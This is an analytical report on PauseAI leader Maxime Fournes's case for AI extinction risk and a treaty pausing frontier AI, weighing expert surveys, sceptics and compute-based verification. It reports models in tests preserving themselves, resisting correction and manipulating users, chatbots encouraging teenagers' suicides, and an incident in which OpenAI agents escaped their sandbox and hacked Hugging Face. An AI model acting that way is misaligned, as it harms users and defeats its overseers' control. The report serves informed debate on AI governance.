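# Maxime Fournes's case for existential risk from AI and a pause on frontier development

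## Who is Maxime Fournes, and what is he asking for?

Maxime Fournes is a French former machine learning engineer who runs PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for governments to stop companies from training ever more powerful general-purpose AI. He thinks the race to build machines more intelligent than people could kill everyone, and that only a binding treaty between states can end the race. Before he began campaigning in 2023, he spent about ten years working in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI systems.

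### From deep learning to PauseAI

Fournes and his organisation, PauseAI, have given slightly different dates for his change of mind about AI. In an interview for Gresea's *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of a Belgian economics quarterly, he says that from 2020 he began to think very powerful models might be five or ten years away rather than a hundred. PauseAI, in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* (2025), dates his alarm to after OpenAI's 2022 release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. In the personal note that closes *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), a post he wrote with Matilda da Rui, he says he became convinced in 2023 that the AI race was the most urgent danger of the time. Probably all three are right, and his worry grew slowly. He took a sabbatical, spent about six months working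 out where he could have the most impact, and joined PauseAI in November 2023.

PauseAI was then six months old. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and now chairs its board. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold to start it. Fournes worked for the group full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly building the French chapter, Pause IA, which he still calls the work he is proudest of. When PauseAI made him CEO in December 2025, it credited him with many podcast episodes that had passed 100,000 views and with protests that had drawn about thirty articles in the French press. Those figures come from his employer, in a newsletter that also sought donations. Clémence Peyrot, a former campaign manager at an animal advocacy group, took over from him in France.

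PauseAI was small when Fournes took it over, and it still is. Da Rui and Fournes put its total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, for work in more than fifteen countries. Under the new leadership, a small paid executive, answerable to a board, replaced a steering group of about twenty people. Holly Elmore runs a separate organization, PauseAI US, which has its own approach. PauseAI has formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, so Elmore's statements do not represent Fournes's views.

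Gresea's interviewer introduced Fournes as a former deep learning researcher and chief data scientist. He also worked in quantitative finance, where firms trade on mathematical models. That experience informs his politics more than his view of AI. He uses fund managers' fear of being wrong alone to explain why politicians who share his worry keep quiet about it. He knows the technology from working as an engineer, but he mostly relays AI safety researchers' findings about its dangers and offers no results of his own, so his case is about as strong as theirs.

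### The terms he uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. Fournes uses a more exact definition from *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which an AGI is a system at or above human level on every dimension of intelligence that recognised tests can measure. The systems he had in mind when he spoke to Gresea didn't meet this definition, because they did better than adults on some dimensions but worse than children on others.

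Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Fournes sees little difference between this and AGI. He counts a machine that merely matched people on every test as a form of superintelligence from the start, because it would already work around the clock, process information some fifty times faster and run in huge numbers of copies. He therefore treats a forecast about AGI as a forecast about superintelligence, and anyone who expects a long gap between the two will find his dates for superintelligence too early.

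Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Fournes thinks the default route to it is that people gradually hand over decisions to machines until humans make none themselves.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Fournes counts any event that would kill more than 95% of humanity or permanently destroy civilisation's potential. His threshold is looser than extinction, since 5% of today's population is some 400 million people, although he adds that humanity would by definition never recover. He defines catastrophic risk, the next level down, as more than a million deaths or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and he includes the 2008 subprime crisis. This second category is very wide, so when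 Fournes or PauseAI speak of "catastrophic and existential" risk together, it is worth asking which of the two their evidence is about.

Gresea's editors blurred the definition in their introduction by writing that Fournes argues superintelligence *would* kill more than 95% of humanity. In the interview, he uses that figure only as the threshold for what counts as an existential risk.

### The argument and the demand

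On becoming CEO, Fournes told PauseAI that the people he opposes are building "a God-like entity that will basically most likely kill everyone". The reasoning behind that sentence lies scattered over his longer texts. Put in order, it runs:

1. Superintelligence may come soon. In February 2026 he told members of the European Parliament that most researchers at frontier labs expect AGI in two to five years, a remark quoted in PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.
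2. Nobody knows how to keep it under control. Engineers train neural networks without really knowing what the networks have learned, and Fournes sees no clear path to a solution.
3. Competition stops developers from halting alone. Whoever slows down expects a rival to pull ahead.
4. So states must halt them together, by treaty.

The claim about timing mainly adds urgency. If superintelligence were thirty years away, diplomats would have longer to negotiate, but someone who accepted the rest of the argument would still want the treaty in place before then.

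Fournes's case depends far more on the claim about control, but that claim isn't enough by itself, because an uncontrolled machine might in principle do little harm. In the Gresea interview, he also says that humanity would probably not survive an unaligned superintelligence. He argues that even a small chance of extinction would justify drastic action.

Fournes sets two conditions for resuming work towards AGI, and both must be met. The first is a verifiable solution to alignment. The second is an answer to who would govern a machine that could automate all human labour, how societies would share the wealth, and how they would prevent an unprecedented concentration of power.

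Da Rui and Fournes concede that a unilateral pause is not a long-term answer to competition. They sort the people who keep the race going into those who don't know the danger, those who see it but fear that dropping out would make things worse, and those who are reckless. They expect to persuade the first two groups and want the treaty to bind the third.

PauseAI asks supporters to sign a statement calling for an international treaty that would stop anyone from training the strongest general-purpose models "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. A few months before Fournes became CEO, PauseAI (2025) deleted the word "temporary" from the statement because some readers took it as a prediction that safety would come quickly. The pause therefore has no set length, and it would never end if alignment turned out to be insoluble. Fournes seems comfortable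 with that. He told Gresea that after a pause, humanity would choose collectively *whether* to create entities more intelligent than itself, as well as how.

The pause Fournes wants is narrower than the name PauseAI suggests. He describes the movement as pro-technology, and would leave existing systems in use and steer research towards specialised AI for fields such as medicine and education. He also rules out violence, including damage to property, and says PauseAI immediately bans any community member who jokes about destroying a data centre.

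By September 2026, Fournes had proposed in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* that campaigners press Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and press the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to convene a summit for such a treaty.

### The goal and the instrument

Fournes wants to prevent a catastrophe, and he asks for a pause because he thinks it is the best available way to do that. He and da Rui call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and write that they would back a better instrument if one emerged. He had made much the same point to Gresea some months earlier, when he called the pause a means of regaining control of the situation.

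The movement Fournes leads is built around a treaty to pause frontier AI development, though he is prepared to drop that demand. When a reader doubted that a treaty was the right final goal, he replied that a movement needs one clear, concrete demand to hold it together, and that a precise demand is harder for hostile politicians to capture. He also believes in the policy on its merits, because he thinks a sane world would choose a pause when handling a technology this dangerous. Whether or not a pause is agreed, he hopes to leave behind a large constituency of organised voters whose concern politicians can see and count. These voters could also support lesser measures, such as an international AI agency or agreed red lines.

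This is coherent, but the promise to switch is weaker than it sounds. Da Rui and Fournes don't say what would show that another approach is better, so it is hard to hold them to the promise. The features that make the pause a good rallying point would also make it hard to abandon. PauseAI has thousands of supporters who joined to demand a pause, and its charter forbids chapters to contradict the movement's core positions. If Fournes replaced that demand with, say, a licensing scheme, he would lose a good part of what he has built.

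The flexible tone had also gone by the summer of 2026. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026) appeared after an incident in which, by its account, OpenAI's agents escaped their training environment and attacked another company. It has no byline, but the writer mentions being busy "running PauseAI", so Fournes almost certainly wrote it. It calls coordinating to pause frontier development "the only solution guaranteed to work". That is too strong. If every developer stopped, no new frontier models would appear, almost by definition, but the hard part is getting developers to agree to stop and keep to the agreement, and nothing guarantees that they will.

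In the same message, Fournes dismisses the most obvious alternative. He calls empirical alignment research (experiments on how AI models behave and how to correct them) a complete failure as a field, tells the people in it to quit immediately, and tells funders to move their money to treaty work and advocacy. Yet in the Gresea interview he had called alignment research chronically underfunded and wanted resources concentrated on it during a pause. The two positions are consistent if he objects only to doing this work while the race continues, since he now thinks it gives the labs cover and speeds them up. Still, a donor who read both texts would get opposite advice about where to send money today. Fournes remains open in principle to another instrument, but by mid-2026 he doesn't seem to have had one in mind.

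### His main public statements

Most of what Fournes has published as CEO is campaign writing. It documents what he wants and how he hopes to get it well, but gives a much weaker account of why he believes his premises.

- Podcasts have given him much of his audience. In delaware's *AI*, from his Pause IA days, he compares the possible devastation from AI to that of the atomic bomb. For Humanity's *Can't We Just Pause AI?* (2026) ranges over burnout, strategy, job losses and the backlash against data centres.
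- He spoke at a conference inside the European Parliament on Monday 23 February 2026, which PauseAI had scheduled for the end of a training weekend for its volunteers. PauseAI reported the speech as a handful of quotations. They cover the "unacceptable risk" of the race, the limits of the EU's AI Act, and Europe's hold over the supply of advanced chips.
- The long post with da Rui dates from about June 2026, since the authors say that their money will run out in four months, in October. It is an appeal for funds, addressed to readers who mostly accept already that AI could be an existential threat, and da Rui and Fournes say themselves that it contains comparatively little about the merits of a pause. It is also a joint text, with significant contributions from Benjamin Schmidt of PauseAI Germany. Only the passage on finance and the closing note are explicitly in Fournes's own voice.
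- *Crunch Time is Now* followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, in September 2026. Fournes tells readers to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers, joining protests and speaking out. He gives his own state of mind as "Hopeful, stressed, terrified, ecstatic" and doesn't argue for the premises at all.

That leaves the Gresea interview as the main source for his reasoning. Over nine pages, the interviewer pushes back, asking whether talk of extinction serves the AI companies, whether Washington and Beijing could ever agree, and whether the whole subject distracts from harm that AI does now. Fournes answers with reasons but gives few references. Apart from the paper on AGI, the only research publication the interview cites is the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a review of the science, coordinated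 by Yoshua Bengio. Fournes gives no source for several of his most striking figures. His examples are also dated, since the newest model he mentions is Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

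## Why does Fournes think advanced AI could cause human extinction?

### Alignment

Fournes considers alignment the most solid and most worrying part of AI safety research. In the Gresea interview, he starts with how companies make their systems. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can run the resulting network, but they can't read what it has learned. They therefore can't predict how it will act in a situation that training never covered, or be sure that it has the goals they meant to give it.

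Fournes is certain that AI systems get harder to control as they get more powerful. He points to dozens of tests in which models acted to preserve themselves, resisted correction or manipulated users, and to teenagers who killed themselves after encouragement from chatbots they had grown attached to. He argues that AGI would be a point of no return, because hacking favours attackers over defenders and because people would hand decisions to AI until they made none themselves. If the resulting superintelligence were unaligned, humanity would probably not survive.

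Fournes argues for the early steps, but he only asserts the last one, that a machine with the wrong goals would kill people rather than run the economy badly or ignore them. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* made this complaint about extinction warnings in 2023, saying that so specific an event needs a specific explanation. The suicides are a terrible case of behaviour that developers never intended, but they don't provide that explanation, because the chatbots weren't resisting anyone's control.

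Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Fournes credits with developing the idea, argue that a system is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running and commands more resources. A capable enough system therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off and to take things they need to live. Yoshua Bengio has warned of machines with their own "preservation goals" (Fortune, 2025). The Brussels computer scientist Hugues Bersini, interviewed in the same issue of Gresea's quarterly, gives the example of an AI that diverts a hospital's electricity to optimise its own production. To cause extinction, the system must also pursue its goals single-mindedly for a long time and be able to defeat the humans who fight back. Sceptics reject these premises, and Fournes doesn't defend them.

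The gradual handover of decisions to AI could happen without a conflict, but it wouldn't obviously kill anyone either. It could still be an existential catastrophe on Fournes's definition, which includes the permanent loss of civilisation's potential. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that everyone would die, and his case would be stronger if he made it more often.

The tests Fournes mentions show that models sometimes behave in ways their makers didn't want, but they don't by themselves show that control gets harder as models become more powerful. To show that, researchers would have to run the same tests on weaker and stronger models and find that the stronger ones did worse. Fournes cites no such comparison. His argument is also about systems that nobody has built yet, so tests on today's models can make it somewhat more or less plausible but can't settle it.

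In an undated flyer, PauseAI says OpenAI's official plan is to use future AI systems to solve the alignment problem. This plan is weak because a system that had learned the wrong goals would be a poor judge of whether its successors had the right ones.

### How likely do experts think extinction is?

Fournes told Gresea that AI safety researchers put the probability of human extinction from AI at about 30% on average, and that even a tenth of that would justify an unprecedented mobilisation. He gave no source for the 30%, but his old chapter, Pause IA, has a ranking of such estimates, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, which includes the average opinion of 44 safety researchers in 2021. That average almost certainly comes from Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), which is probably also the source of Fournes's number.

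If so, he has misdescribed it. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, not how likely extinction was. A future in which everyone lives but most of its potential value is lost would also count.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a broader claim when he spoke beside Fournes at the European Parliament in February 2026. According to PauseAI, he said "most experts" put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. We can check this claim against two larger surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Ezra Karger and colleagues, in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023),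 ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) debated their estimates.

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Future drastically less valuable for want of safety research | Mean about 30%, median 20% |
| Grace and colleagues | Published AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Medians of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording |
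| Karger and colleagues | Specialists in AI risk | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

In the Grace survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded, so "most experts" is true on one wording at best. Russell, however, was speaking of the risk if superintelligence arrives, which should be higher than the overall risk, and opinion may have shifted since these surveys. His range also has some support inside the labs. *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's leading engineers puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next few years above 10%. Russell also said that eight in ten top AI researchers are convinced AGI will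 lead to a loss of control. PauseAI's account gives no source for that claim, which is very hard to reconcile with a median estimate of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through failure to control AI.

Fournes's fallback figure of 3% is much better supported than his 30%, since it happens to match the specialists' median in the Karger tournament. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one chance in 260, a risk most people would find intolerable in a power station. In The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, Bengio similarly calls even a small chance of catastrophe unacceptable and says major risks could materialise in five to ten years.

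Pieuvre's *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026) objects that nobody can calculate a probability of extinction. That is right, in that there are no past superintelligences from which to work out a rate. Fournes should therefore present estimates of this probability as opinions. The same lack of data also prevents anyone from calculating that the risk is negligible.

### Pace

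Fournes told members of the European Parliament, without citing a poll, that most researchers at frontier labs expected AGI in two to five years, meaning between early 2028 and early 2031.

At least one very senior figure, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, has a more aggressive forecast. He puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). But Fournes's definition of AGI is very demanding, and a system could meet Legg's definition well before it met Fournes's.

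People outside the labs give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The gap is partly due to the survey's demanding threshold and probably also to who is answering. Lab researchers see unreleased models, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job building it. As far as anyone can tell, Fournes reported the lab view accurately enough, but he told legislators about the most alarmed group without mentioning that others gave dates about twenty years later.

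Fournes's claims about measured progress are better supported. He told Gresea that the length of task AI can complete on its own was doubling every four to seven months, and had gone from 30 minutes to two hours in a year. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, calls this length the time horizon and defines it as how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

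An increase from 1 to 27 hours in 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is at the fast end of Fournes's range. METR estimates that the current rate is faster, at about one doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate had held for the whole period, the horizon would now be about 47 hours, so either progress has sped up or the two endpoints don't measure quite the same thing. The change in measurement certainly explains part of the gap, because METR has switched to new, harder tasks.

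If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028. That would fit Fournes's window, but it would not by itself be AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks and success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Fournes also told Gresea that exponential growth in capabilities brings exponential growth in risks. He offers no argument for this, and it doesn't follow, since safeguards could improve too.

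### The race

Fournes argues that only some of the people who see the danger and keep building AI are reckless. He and da Rui propose a different remedy for each of their three groups.

- **The unaware**, among them some companies and governments and most of the public, need to learn that the race is on and that a pause is an option.
- **The trapped** need a believable way out, which means making a pause politically rewarding and having the technical arrangements ready when their rivals are willing to sign.
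- **The reckless** will gamble everyone's lives for a chance of winning, so only a binding treaty will stop them.

AI labs are caught in what economists call a coordination failure. Suppose two labs would both rather halt together than race. If one stops alone, the other still builds the system, and the lab that stopped loses its business and any influence over how safely the work is done. So each lab keeps building whatever the other does, and they end up in a race that neither wanted.

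There is decent evidence that many people in the industry see themselves this way. franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted a global coordination system that would let developers slow down or stop without fearing that a rival would pull ahead. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google petitioned Washington to slow the release of the most advanced models, according to Journal du Net's *IA : plus de 1 100 salariés d'Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta et Google* (2026).

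Outsiders can't tell the trapped players in the typology from the reckless ones. Both keep training bigger models, and both can say they would stop if everyone else did. A company that would rather win than have everyone stop doesn't have a coordination problem that a treaty could solve, and it will fight the treaty. Fournes's plan works best if most of the important players are trapped, and he can't show that they are.

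He also thinks waiting makes all this harder. Da Rui and Fournes argue that countries are building AI into public services, critical infrastructure and defence, and that a government will struggle to act against the companies that run these systems. They add that parties and states are committing themselves to claims that AI will bring economic windfalls. They say the industry already lobbies effectively, and that more powerful AI will give its owners more power, including the ability to use AI to shape public opinion.

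"Control" here means governments' control over AI companies, which is a different thing from engineers' control over a model.

The infrastructure point seems the strongest, because dependence on a supplier is hard to reverse. Once an army or a tax office runs on one company's models, a minister who wants to halt that company has to explain what will replace them. But delay could also help campaigners. Da Rui and Fournes expect rising public awareness to make their work easier, and the burst of attention after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave campaigners an opportunity they had never had. It is unclear whether delay helps or hurts them overall.

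### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, is the best-known French sceptic. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

Part of his case is technical. At the VivaTech conference, he said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer no path to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge humans have accumulated, Park Ji-eun of the Korean outlet iNews24 reported. He added that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

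Mathematics and software are a large exception, because they make up much of AI research. LeCun also expects more capable machines to come from an alternative to language models, which he is building, and Fournes's worry applies to those machines too. The point about gradual progress is a good reply to stories of overnight takeover but a weaker one to Fournes, whose default scenario is itself gradual.

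LeCun's other argument concerns incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blames bad engineering, saying that the agents did what their makers had asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were leaky. He may well be right, and if so, the incident is poor evidence of machines with goals of their own. But LeCun also says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If that is true, his claim that such incidents are "totally preventable" is not very reassuring, because prevention would depend on those same labs.

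Luc Julia, Renault's scientific director, objects to picturing AI as a being. He titled a 2019 book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). According to Interstices, a French site about computing research, the book's message is that AI is a powerful tool but very unlike its image in science fiction. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who now works in Paris, also calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, and thinks it is very harmful for such talk to dominate public debate.

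Fournes generally tells people who judge AI by its current state to look at its trajectory instead. That is a strong reply to a book from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, but a weaker one to Jordan, who doubts that the endpoint of that trajectory is a meaningful concept. In its flyer, PauseAI answers LeCun differently. It concedes that experts disagree but says it would be "stunningly reckless" to ignore the warnings. This is an argument for caution that doesn't address LeCun's technical points.

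### Is extinction talk a distraction?

Some critics think warnings of extinction serve AI companies' interests. In franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, calls them "fear marketing" by American competitors who want regulation to hold back their rivals. *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published in the French labour magazine NVO, argues that belief in an extinction threat lets the tech giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation.

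Fournes replied to this charge in the Gresea interview. He said that the idea came from independent researchers, and that the companies had largely stopped mentioning it for about a year and a half because it brought bad press. He told people to listen instead to safety researchers at non-profits, many of whom could earn millions in the labs. He is right about the idea's origins. His claim that the companies had gone quiet was doubtful even then. *AI Industry Leaders*, by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answering "Yes" in October 2025 when asked whether superintelligence was still the greatest threat to mankind's existence. By late 2026 the claim was out of date, as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were both warning in public. LeCun calls their warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable, so the sceptics disagree about who benefits from the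 fear.

Low pay is good evidence that safety researchers are sincere, but not that they are right. Fournes also calls the field's conclusions unanimous, but this agreement is weak evidence when people mostly enter the field because they are already worried.

Other critics accept that the campaigners mean well but think they distract from the harm AI does now. Gresea's interviewer listed hidden labour, environmental damage and surveillance. Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, adds the sceptics' worries about a financial bubble, the deskilling of work and military use of AI, though he admits some doubt about his own scepticism. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) weighs five scenarios and suggests that the most credible danger may be unemployment, disinformation and social division. The American cognitive scientist Gary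 Marcus (2026) goes further, writing in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end of the world has made the real problems worse.

Fournes replies that too few people know about any of the risks, and that those who learn about one kind tend to learn about the other. He also argues that it takes about six months to analyse a problem and one or two years to regulate it, so governments that look only at current harms will always be dealing with the models of three years ago. He disagrees with Marcus and Jordan about public alarm, and wrote in an online comment that getting more people to "freak out as fast as possible" was the best way to lower the odds of extinction.

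The best evidence favours Fournes over the claim that worry about existential risk crowds out worry about AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. The experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money, where a trade-off is more likely.

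## What would the treaty halt, and how would it be enforced?

### PauseAI's proposal

The most detailed version of the treaty Fournes campaigns for is a proposal by PauseAI (2024), dated 9 October 2024, fourteen months before he became CEO. PauseAI still had that version on its website in May 2026.

PauseAI wants national leaders to agree the treaty at a summit and every UN member state to sign it. The American and Chinese signatures matter most, and the route of a Paris march that Pause IA called for 14 November 2026 reflects this. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) describes it as running from the American embassy to the Chinese one. The treaty would set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would be more powerful, because developers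 would also need its approval to deploy a model and to start training any model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That is tiny, since models of that size run on phones.

Above a much higher line, nobody could train a general-purpose system at all unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system would cross the line if it met any of these tests:

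- more than 10¹² parameters
- more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute
- capabilities that its developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

The capability test now matters most, because the compute test alone would let through a model like DeepSeek-R1. This Chinese model from January 2025 is better than GPT-4 at mathematics and coding but took only about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). But the capability test requires someone to predict, before a model exists, what it will be able to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that PauseAI itself thinks this test may be hard to enforce.

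The ban exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It is less clear whether training a narrow model with more than a billion parameters would still require the agency's approval. Fournes wants to steer research towards specialised medical AI, so PauseAI should clarify this.

The ban has no end date, and PauseAI expects training costs to fall until someone could build a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. For that stage, it suggests limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on advances in computer hardware, including chip design. These limits would be far more intrusive than anything else in the proposal, and they are hard to reconcile with Fournes's description of the movement as pro-technology.

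In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes described their goal as a "treaty with teeth", meaning a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a standing body to enforce it. They gave no numbers and left the technical framework mostly to policy organisations and experts. The emphasis has moved from an agency that approves projects to one that enforces a halt. But the plan still lacks penalties, as PauseAI's 2024 proposal names none for a state that cheats.

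### How inspectors would find a hidden run

Large training runs need a lot of equipment. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 3,250 H100s for 90 days and draw perhaps 4 or 5 megawatts. PauseAI lists many ways of detecting such a run, and they work best in combination.

Chip tracking would show where the hardware is. Manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer to a registry, and investigators could check the reports against customs and financial records. If 3,000 chips left a factory and never turned up in a declared data centre, someone would have to explain where they went. Investigators could also find undeclared sites by their power consumption and heat. This works well for the largest data centres, but a 5-megawatt site would be harder to detect because an ordinary factory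 might use as much power.

The treaty would leave existing models in service, so data centre owners could secretly switch some of their chips from answering users' questions to training. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuous physical access to detect this until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, judge that basic logging of how companies use their chips can't verify a slowdown because it is too easy to cheat. They estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

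Whistleblowers could expose a training run that the hardware checks missed. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. A tip could trigger a challenge inspection, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows when one member suspects another of cheating.

The biggest gap in enforcement is the chips companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find them, because the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding some.

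### ASML and Zeiss

Fournes told members of the European Parliament that Europe already has leverage over the supply of new chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines and relies on optics from the German company Zeiss. According to PauseAI, ASML has already blocked some exports on national security grounds and can shut its machines down remotely. For a protest in Amsterdam in December 2025, PauseAI demanded that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence and submit to checks by an independent Dutch regulator.

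Fournes is right that ASML is a bottleneck, but it is several steps away from a training run. ASML's customers make chips and don't train frontier models, so each commitment would have to pass from the chipmaker to the chip designer, the data centre and then the AI lab. Shutting down ASML's machines remotely would also stop production of chips for phones and laptops. Above all, ASML can restrict only the future supply of chips. That would make a treaty easier to police over time, but it wouldn't stop a lab from using the chips it already has.

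### Why a fixed limit erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The table illustrates how each rate would affect a run that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. It again assumes 40% efficiency and a 90-day run.

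| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold gains | H100s | FLOP needed, sixfold gains | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 10²⁵ | 3,250 |
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 1,080 | 1.7×10²⁴ | 540 |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁴ | 360 | 2.8×10²³ | 90 |
| 3 | 3.7×10²³ | 120 | 4.6×10²² | 15 |

At the sixfold rate, a model originally ruled out by a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 1/36 of that limit after two years. After three years, training it would take fifteen chips, which would fit in a cupboard.

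The table probably overstates the danger from very small clusters. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help a lot in huge training runs and hardly at all in small ones. By one account in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), such improvements supplied a factor of 2,700 of the 6,930-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, and everything else supplied a factor of 2.6. A ban on large runs would probably also slow the gains, because researchers could no longer test ideas at scale.

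Still, Anthropic's own figures suggest that compute limits are becoming less effective. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most recent progress, although compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses capable models and had left the Hugging Face hacking incident outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation start at 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which PauseAI wants a ban.

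*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov's point is a good one, but if that amount keeps falling, monitoring compute would work only for a while.

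The obvious fix is to keep lowering the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that member states review it at least once a year. But as the limit fell, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. PauseAI's capability test would keep the ban from eroding, because a model better than GPT-4 would be illegal however little compute it took to train. Inspectors would still have to find the training run by looking for chips and power use.

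Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that labs set shared limits on pretraining loss instead. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it tracks the result rather than the computing used. Kaplan likes it as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

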